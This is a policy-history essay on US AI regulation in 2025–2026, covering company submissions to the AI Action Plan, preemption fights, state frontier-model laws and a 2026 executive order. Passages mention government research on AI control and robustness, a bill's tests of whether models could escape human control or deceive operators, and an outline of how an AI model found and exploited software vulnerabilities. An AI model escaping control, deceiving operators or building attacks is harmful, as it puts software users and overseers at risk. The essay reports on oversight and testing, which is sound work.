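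The comment period closed on March 15. *Comments Received in Response to*, from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, gives a total of 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates. OSTP director Michael Kratsios said in a White House statement (2025) that the volume reflected Americans' deep interest in AI. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, compared submissions from companies, think tanks and trade groups and found concern about China in nearly all of them.

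### Testing and licences in the company submissions

Two years after Altman asked the Senate to license powerful models, OpenAI no longer mentioned the idea. Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, proposed instead that companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps through a reimagined AI Safety Institute. The government would set up testing at its own secure sites, share classified intelligence about threats, and make it easier for participants to win federal contracts. In return, it would shield participants from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. Lehane made the same offer in an interview quoted by Insurance Journal.

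Lehane also wanted the government to compare American AI with rivals' AI and check foreign models for backdoors. Lutnick gave CAISI both tasks in June. OpenAI may have influenced him, though officials could easily have come up with the same ideas themselves.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI on testing. Anthropic (2025) wrote that developers should be required to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them, but it did not ask for an approval requirement. The government first needed to be able to gather and judge such evidence, so Anthropic wanted it to keep the AI Safety Institute, provide classified computers for testing, and have NIST develop the tests with the intelligence agencies. To explain the urgency, the company reported that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development.

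In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", but it supported voluntary evaluations, especially where the government knew more than companies did, as with nuclear weapons. Its objection to "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models came in a passage about foreign governments. Its most original proposal was "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government on a few narrow tests and other countries would accept the results instead of demanding their own tests. This gave a competitive reason for testing, since tests with the US government could speed up an American company's sales abroad.

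The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed any regulation of model development. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) pointed out that the law forbids using a computer to hurt somebody but doesn't dictate how to build one. They wanted the government to treat AI the same way, by enforcing existing laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms. They called even reporting requirements a "competitive threat" to start-ups, some of which have no lawyer on staff.

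Their principle rules out pre-approval, however quick the review. The principle works best for harms that courts can punish and compensate afterwards, but supporters of pre-approval worry mostly about harms too large for that, such as a biological attack. The point about lawyers is also weak against a rule that, like Biden's, applies only above a high computing threshold.

### What the companies made of DeepSeek

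Four of these five companies cited DeepSeek to support quite different requests. Google did not mention DeepSeek and named China only when complaining about patents that foreign firms might use to obstruct American companies.

Lehane thought DeepSeek's R1 was at best on par with several American models, but he wrote that it showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He also argued that the race depended on copyright law. If Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American companies could not rely on fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

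Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's R1 showed how failing to prioritise competitiveness might slow American development and let other countries catch up. They did not name any American rule that had helped DeepSeek.

Meta used DeepSeek to defend open-weight models, including its own Llama. It did not publicise its submission at first (Meyer, 2025, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*), but it gave a copy to the newsletter Platformer. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's warning that export controls on open models would take America out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. This is a better use of the example, since DeepSeek had released its weights openly.

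Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson. It judged that R1 did not have dangerous capabilities, but found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was clearly malicious. It therefore wanted the government to be able to quickly test any new model, foreign or American. It also asked for tighter controls on chips, including a change to a rule that let buyers in many countries order up to about $40 million worth of advanced chips without review, which it thought smugglers could exploit.

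Platformer's columnist, whose boyfriend works at Anthropic, observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it became known. The column also compared Anthropic's habit of presenting AI risks as national security issues to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. The observation about OpenAI and Meta suggests that DeepSeek changed how companies argued more than what they asked for. It doesn't show that their arguments are wrong, since lobbyists routinely cite the latest news.

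Neither OpenAI nor Google estimated how long a safety review would take or how much it would reduce the American lead. Lehane did give figures for a different approval process, FedRAMP, under which federal officials check the security of cloud services before agencies use them. He said it took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent, and saw no clear evidence that the extra time protected government data any better. Anyone designing a licence for AI models should worry about this example of slow federal approval. But Lehane proposed fixing FedRAMP with a faster path and clear criteria, rather than abolishing it.

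### The complaint about state laws

The companies agreed most about state regulation of AI. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed that the federal government regulate the market for models while states punish harmful conduct. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise costs, and JPMorgan Chase and Uber asked for federal preemption.

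A single federal law could in principle be stricter than any state's, and Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed something similar in 2023. OpenAI and Google wanted the federal government to preempt state laws but did not propose mandatory federal testing of models in their place. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

### Removing red tape

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, under the title "Winning the Race". Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 proposed actions and names Dean Ball, an adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). They compare AI to the space race and predict that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military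 benefits.

The AI Action Plan lists its first set of actions under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". It says that the private sector must be free of bureaucracy if America is to keep its global leadership. In January the White House had called Biden's order itself onerous, but the plan says that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is a fairer description of a reporting duty that held up no releases. The plan comes no closer than this to discussing what the duty might have led to, which could have included licensing.

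The AI Action Plan proposed that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal regulations were hindering AI. The White House budget office would then work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered it, including guidance and agreements between agencies. The Federal Trade Commission would review investigations begun under Biden, along with its existing orders and settlements, and try to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called reopening settled cases a marked departure from traditional practice.

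The plan also put pressure on the states, shortly after an attempt to suspend their AI laws had failed in Congress. Agencies awarding discretionary AI-related funding were to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would also examine whether state AI laws interfered with its powers under the Communications Act of 1934. Neither measure would repeal a state law.

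It is hard to tell how much a state would risk, because the drafters did not define a burdensome law. They promised not to interfere with "prudent" laws that did not unduly restrict innovation, but left each agency to decide which laws qualified. The Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’* warns that agencies could reward or punish states as they saw fit, and gives a $100 million programme of university research grants as an example of funding that might be at risk. The warning carries some weight because the libertarian foundation generally favours deregulation.

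### Testing, security and incident response

The same document contains a large programme to find out what AI models can do. Its text, preserved in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), acknowledges that the "inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It says that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict and the model hard to use where lives are at stake.

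This is close to the assurance doubt, and the Trump administration had not previously put it so clearly. The drafters' response was more research. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would run a programme with CAISI on three problems:

- interpretability, meaning how to explain what happens inside a model
- control, meaning how to keep an AI system within set limits
- robustness, meaning how to make a model withstand attempts to manipulate it

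Several agencies would also organise a hackathon in which academics looked for weaknesses in AI systems.

The AI Action Plan also proposed work on the science of evaluation. NIST and other agencies would study how to measure models, publish guidance so that each agency could run its own tests, and meet researchers at least twice a year to compare methods. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would fund secure, realistic settings for testing AI systems. The plan also said that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. A regulator like the FDA can already keep medical products off the market, so evaluations could eventually inform approval of AI for particular uses, even if nobody has to approve the underlying model.

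CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The AI Action Plan justified this partly by the race, arguing that because America was ahead, dangers found in American models were a preview of what adversaries would soon have. This is a good reason to test early, so that the government has time to prepare defences, but a weaker reason to hold a model back, since adversaries would soon have the same capability anyway.

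The plan does less on laboratory security than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic wanted faster security clearances, new standards for protecting the computers that train models, and regular exchanges of classified intelligence with the companies. The plan includes a broad instruction for the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help developers protect themselves from hackers and disloyal staff. It also includes a more specific action on technical standards for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies.

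Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. NIST would help include AI in the standards and equipment of teams that respond to cyberattacks, and agencies would add AI to their emergency procedures. Developers had no new duty to report incidents, so the government would mostly depend on them to volunteer the information.

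The section on biology is much stricter. Research institutions that receive federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The plan calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The drafters evidently did not regard every safety check as red tape. The plan gives no reason for the stricter approach. One possible reason is that a DNA order is easier to check against a list of known pathogens than a general-purpose model is to check for everything it might do.

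### Exports, chips and electricity

The drafters wanted the government to do more in the race with rivals over chips and power. The Commerce Department would help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software to allies, with support from the Export-Import Bank. It would also tighten controls on what adversaries could buy. AGORA's copy of the text includes a proposal to explore using location features in advanced chips to detect whether they had reached a forbidden country. New controls would also cover parts of chip-making machines. Allies that undercut American controls could face tariffs, or restrictions on foreign products made with American technology.

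Export controls often require a company to get a license before it sells a controlled chip to certain countries, and officials can refuse. The AI Action Plan therefore accepted making American companies wait for a government decision when the wait also held back a rival. Google had warned that export controls could put American firms at a disadvantage, and it thought the rules Biden issued in January 2025 burdened cloud providers disproportionately.

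The plan combines deregulation with intervention on electricity and data centres. It proposes exempting more data centres from environmental review, offering them federal land, and having the government prevent power stations from closing too early. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

The plan names China only when it discusses the grid, censorship in Chinese models (which CAISI was to study), and the influence of Chinese companies on international standards. The section on red tape refers only to "global leadership". So the plan names China when it calls for the government to build, investigate or negotiate, but not when it calls for the government to stop regulating.

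### Reception and execution

Most of the companies were pleased with the plan. Anthropic welcomed its support for safety testing and said many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. In October, OpenAI (2025) praised the plan for recognising how much America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. NetChoice (2025), a technology trade group, agreed with the plan's approach to the states and said that 50 different sets of rules would give global rivals an advantage.

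*White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) reported that critics thought the plan favoured the largest technology companies. They had a point about red tape, but the companies did not get everything they wanted. The plan does not mention copyright, although Lehane had claimed that the race depended on it. It also does not offer the liability protection he wanted in exchange for voluntary testing.

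Two partners at Andreessen Horowitz saw the plan as part of a larger change from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) attributes this change partly to China's rapid progress. China's progress may explain the change in public debate, but the federal government had never paused AI, and Trump promised to repeal Biden's order before R1 was released.

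The plan had no legal force, but IAPP, which compared the public comments with the White House's priorities, notes that Trump released three executive orders alongside it that bound federal agencies. The orders covered permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and "woke AI" in government. The last followed the plan's proposal that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias, which still let developers sell biased models to other customers.

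By the middle of 2026, agencies had carried out several other parts of the plan, covering both deregulation and testing. Pozza, a lawyer at Wiley Rein, reported that OSTP asked the public on September 24, 2025, which federal rules were hindering AI. This was the first action on the plan's red-tape list, though requesting comments is much easier than repealing rules. CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, and in May 2026 it signed testing agreements with three more developers.

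### Whether the plan rules out approval

The AI Action Plan comes closest to rejecting pre-approval in its section on open-weight models, which says that whether and how to release a model, open or closed, is "fundamentally up to the developer". A government that held to this could not run a licensing system. But the plan gives no argument for the statement, which shares a sentence with a promise to support open models, and it does not discuss licensing anywhere else. It also warns against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", which leaves room for a different position later.

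The AI Action Plan provides for much of what a licensing body would need, including testers with access to frontier models, experts from the weapons and intelligence agencies, and a research programme to improve the tests. It does not set a level of danger at which a model should stay off the market, give anyone the power to refuse a release, or require developers to submit their models. A later government could add those three things without redoing the technical work.

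As a statement of motives, the plan supports the competitiveness argument more strongly than anything the administration had published before. It says outright that American companies need freedom from red tape to keep their lead. It also says that nobody fully understands how frontier models work, but does not use this as an argument against approval. It treats this mainly as a problem for the armed forces, who might not be able to rely on a model in combat, and does not discuss what it means for a company deciding whether to release one.

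## Congress and the states: where the race argument won and where it lost

Congress was arguing about AI and China before the White House published its action plan in July 2025. At a Senate hearing in May, technology executives agreed that requiring government approval before release would be a mistake. Eight weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ban on state AI laws. The ban's supporters considered it essential for beating China.

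### The hearing of May 2025

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, held the hearing on May 8. His witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. According to the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz asked a leading question about how harmful it would be to winning the race if America copied the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI.

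Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Two years earlier he had asked a different Senate committee to create an agency to license powerful models.

In his question, Cruz wrongly assumed that the EU requires approval for frontier models. He also said that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it.

Altman's reasons had less to do with approval than his answer suggested, since only the last one applied to it. He said that a country needs computing power, algorithms and data, all three, to make the best models. He then warned against uncompetitive rules on training data and against failing to build enough data centres and chip factories. Finally, he said that if rules prevented American companies from building what people wanted, people would use a better product from somebody else.

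Altman gave a more relevant example later, when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI often left the EU out when it launched new features and models, because of the "long process before a model can go out" there. This put European users "some number of months behind". No witness came closer to estimating how long a review might take. His answer is reasonable evidence that regulation can delay sales in one market, but OpenAI kept developing its models and selling them elsewhere in the meantime.

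Su agreed with Altman. Smith warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels", which he said would really slow innovation. He also gave the best evidence that federal permission can be slow, though it concerned data centres. Microsoft could usually get state and local permits in six to nine months, while the federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. But at the end of the hearing, Smith said he wanted the federal government to lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews", so he apparently did not object to every kind of review.

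Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anybody, even on his side, was proposing European-style pre-approval. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, were not on the committee. The competitiveness argument won easily that morning, but nobody there was defending pre-approval.

### Why Altman changed his mind

Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works." He then compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust that a plane is safe without testing it themselves. The comparison fits poorly with opposing pre-approval, because airlines can't fly passengers in a new type of airliner until the government certifies it.

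The blogger thezvi offered a less flattering explanation in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessing that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the changed mood in Washington. OpenAI had become a bigger business, and Altman told the senators that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

Altman's two positions can be reconciled, because the licence he proposed in 2023 was meant for future systems above some level of capability, and Cruz had asked about something heavy-handed and European. But Altman did not offer the senators a lighter licence, and OpenAI had already dropped the idea of a licence in its submission to the White House that March, so the change was probably company policy by then.

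New fear of China does not explain the rejection of pre-approval well. When Cruz asked how important DeepSeek had been, Altman answered, "Not a huge deal," although he also said that America was ahead by "not a huge amount of time."

None of the witnesses argued that tests are too unreliable to support an approval decision. Smith described a Deployment Safety Board on which Microsoft and OpenAI decided together whether a model was safe to deploy. Microsoft then ran its own tests and released the product once the results were satisfactory. Altman said outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process, and in a written answer after the hearing he praised the company's voluntary work with the AI Safety Institute. Both companies therefore already made release depend on test results. They may have accepted weaker evidence than a regulator would want, but their stated objection was to the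 government making the decision.

### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz finished his questions by asking whether the witnesses would support "a 10-year learning period" during which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant but liked having one light-touch federal approach. Cruz's precedent was Congress's 1998 suspension of certain state taxes on the internet, and he credited such policies with America's success online. He described that pause as lasting ten years, but the original law set it at three, and Congress later extended it several times.

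Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute first proposed an AI moratorium in 2024, according to AP. The House included one in Trump's large tax and spending bill in May. The Senate was considering the bill under a special budget procedure that excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget, so Cruz attached the moratorium to a grant programme. A fact sheet from his Senate Commerce Committee, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, describes a new $500 million fund for building AI systems and infrastructure. Only states that took money from the fund would have to stop enforcing specified restrictions on AI for ten years.

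Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed this. She said the text put conditions on the government's whole $42 billion broadband programme, which would probably produce a nationwide moratorium (Senate Commerce Committee (2025)). If she was right, a state that kept its AI laws would have risked money it was counting on for rural internet access.

China was central to the case for the moratorium. According to the fact sheet, America was at serious risk of "ceding its dominance in the global AI race to China" unless Congress acted soon. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, also invoked the race in comments to The Texas Tribune (2025). A supporter quoted by The Dispatch said a patchwork of state regulations would be a huge mistake because "in China, they're not doing this". The White House advisers Sacks and Kratsios backed the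 measure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

The race argument against state laws was mostly about the cost of compliance. It has some force against a law like SB 1047, because many leading developers are based in California and would probably follow its rules everywhere. It is much weaker against laws on deepfakes or robocalls, which have little to do with how fast companies train frontier models. Chinese companies would also have to obey those laws when serving customers in the same states. Cruz could have limited the moratorium to laws on developing frontier models, but he wrote it to cover far more.

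### What outweighed the race with China

Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. AP attributes the defeat largely to conservatives who distrusted big technology companies, which they accused of suppressing speech during the pandemic and around elections. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, called the measure "AI amnesty" on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged listeners to call their senators. He also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral.

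Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was most concerned about children and musicians. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers from unauthorised imitations of their voices. She argued that Congress could not block state AI laws until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Axios (2025) reported that other Republicans valued their states' existing AI rules or worried about losing internet grants. The Markup (2025) also reported objections about jobs and states' rights.

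Few of these opponents denied that the race mattered. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told AP that everyone in the movement agreed on the need to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so". Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, acknowledged the risks of overregulation and Chinese competition in a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, but opposed the moratorium because it endangered existing state laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest to the worries behind pre-approval when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous.

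Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that would have halved the pause to five years and exempted some state laws. Blackburn then abandoned it and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for deletion on July 1, after four in the morning according to PBS. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for deletion once they knew they had lost. Still, the White House and the leaders of both chambers had backed the measure at the start, and they could not find enough Republican votes to save it.

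The race with China had seemed a decisive argument in May, when it was made against a hypothetical federal licence that no group was pushing for. By July, it was being made against laws that already protected particular people, and Cruz was offering no federal protection in exchange.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*. Republican leaders hoped to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, admitted this was controversial, and the attempt failed.

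### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On September 29, 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill that came closest to pre-approval that year. It would have given the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department could have replaced that threshold only if Congress passed a resolution approving the new one.

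Every developer of such a model would have to take part and, on request, give the department whatever it needed, possibly including the model's code, training data and weights. The department would offer classified tests of how likely a model was to escape human control, deceive its operators, help an adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. Its testers would try to break the model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those real attackers were likely to use. Each developer would then receive a formal report on the risks.

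No one could deploy a covered model in American commerce without complying with these duties, and publishing a model's weights counted as deployment. The fine for a violation was at least $1 million a day.

The bill required developers to take part in the tests before deploying a model, but it didn't require the model to pass, although Nextgov's headline called it an approval framework. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still have released its model. This difference from an approval requirement might have mattered less in practice, because the senators set no deadline for the department to finish a test and didn't specify whether a developer had "participated" once it enrolled or only once the tests were over. Under the stricter reading, officials could have delayed a release by working slowly or asking for more documents. The Romney bill of 2024, by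 contrast, limited its review to 90 days.

The bill would also have required the Energy Department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The plan, based on the test results, would have recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The department would also have had to develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

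Hawley and Blumenthal answered the doubt about assurance by making testing compulsory first, so that Congress could learn from the results before deciding what developers should have to prove about a model. Buhl and colleagues had suggested a similar practice period for regulators.

The senators could plausibly have answered the competitiveness argument too, since few companies were above the threshold and foreign developers would have had to comply before deploying in the United States. But the Senate referred the bill to Cruz's committee on the day they introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action, so they had no chance to make that case. The table of contents for Blackburn's draft of a much larger AI bill includes a programme with the same name and the same obligation to participate (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn).

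### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

On the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the first state law written specifically for frontier models. It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models' weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

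Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the report and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can be fined for breaking its own published framework, but no official has to approve the framework or the model.

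New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The agreed version follows SB 53 closely, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This wasn't pre-approval, because developers would have judged the risk themselves, but the state could have sued them if they judged it badly. In negotiations, Hochul got the prohibition removed and the fines greatly reduced.

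When Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended transparency and incident reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 around those recommendations, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill.

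The states also had practical reasons to stop at disclosure. Neither had a testing body like CAISI, and a state that blocked a model would have faced an immediate fight with its developer and probably with the federal government. Disclosure was easier to defend because the largest developers already published much of this information voluntarily. Both laws also create a record of what companies promised and what went wrong, which is some of what a future regulator would need.

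### The order of December 2025 and the recommendations of March 2026

After two attempts to override state AI laws failed in Congress, Trump signed an executive order against them on December 11, 2025. He argued that heavy regulation could stifle the industry, especially given competition from China, according to AP. He directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. States that kept them could lose some of their broadband funding. Trump also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would override the states.

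Trump had revived the moratorium's threat to broadband money and its appeal to the race with China without needing a vote in Congress. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress set a single national standard for AI. States would be barred from regulating how companies develop AI but could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers. The exception for child safety answered one of Blackburn's main objections to the moratorium. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator, which would rule out a licensing agency like the one Altman had proposed in 2023.

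Members of Congress took up preemption but attached more and more conditions to it. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The text of Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* followed in July, with "Independent Evaluation" in its full title (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would override state laws and let the federal government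 block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

In a little over a year, the proposed pause on state AI laws shrank from ten years to three. Its supporters, who at first offered no federal safety rules in return, were now considering a federal power over model releases. The race with China was still an argument for a single national standard, but it was no longer enough to get the standard passed.

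None of this had become law by mid-September 2026. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick path to doing so. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Nine months after Trump signed the December order, senators were still trying to write the override he wanted, so the order had evidently not settled the matter.

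### Whether voters would accept slower AI

Both sides could point to polls. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) cites a June 2025 survey by Morning Consult and TechNet, a technology trade group. Most respondents supported a national AI standard and thought a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to compete with China. Axios also cites an April 2025 Pew study in which 58% of American adults were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far.

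These findings are compatible because someone can want a single, strict standard. However, neither question involved giving anything up for safety. A spring 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, included such a trade-off. In it, 80% of respondents said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant reducing those rules.

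Such a large margin suggests that politicians who invoked the race were not simply following their voters. But Gallup's question combined safety with data security, which is popular in its own right, and did not specify how much AI would slow down or mention China. A respondent who would accept a few months' delay might answer differently after hearing that a Chinese company would use those months to take the lead. The question also did not distinguish between a duty to publish test results and a government veto over releases, so the result is better evidence of support for laws like SB 53 than for pre-approval.

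## Executive Order 14409: voluntary review before release, June 2026

On June 2, 2026, less than a year and a half after revoking Biden's reporting requirement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities before other organisations can use them. Twelve days earlier, Trump had cancelled the signing of a nearly identical order because he feared it would make America lose its lead over China.

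### The Mythos announcement

On April 7, Anthropic announced a general-purpose model named Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to crash a system or take control of it. It found some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had similar models.

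*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers found the flaws. They put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked Mythos to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a sample attack. Many copies worked at once on different files, and another copy discarded trivial reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

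Mythos was also far better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks. In several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model produced a working attack twice, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for a way to run their own code on someone else's computer and had a working attack the next morning.

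Carlini and colleagues attribute this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for it, so any company building a better programming assistant might end up with a similar model.

Outsiders could not check much of this at first. Software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic could not safely publish the rest, and it had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful. But *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also found the model more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June.

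### Why it alarmed bankers and officials

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) notes that in one of Anthropic's tests, the model broke into a browser in a way that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. That Friday, the Bank of Canada met with Canadian lenders to discuss the model.

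Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, told Fox News the same day that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". He was pleased with the delay, even though Trump opposed AI regulation. Anthropic, however, had presented the decision as its own and said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such models widely.

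Such officials could worry about Mythos more easily than about the dangers discussed at Bletchley. Bessent could see that banks ran on software with thousands of unfixed flaws without having a view on whether AI might escape human control. Cybersecurity was also first on the list of "demonstrable risks" that the Commerce Department had given CAISI in 2025.

The White House was soon controlling access to Anthropic's Mythos without a written procedure. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that it had stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies, and calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking, but the government did not watch its distribution as closely. Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured a voluntary review, perhaps partly because written rules would be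 more predictable.

### The fight over the May draft

On May 6, Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which companies would release risky models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". This was the closest a senior official in Trump's second term had come to endorsing pre-approval. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Her complaint was about government favouritism rather than China or the quality of the tests.

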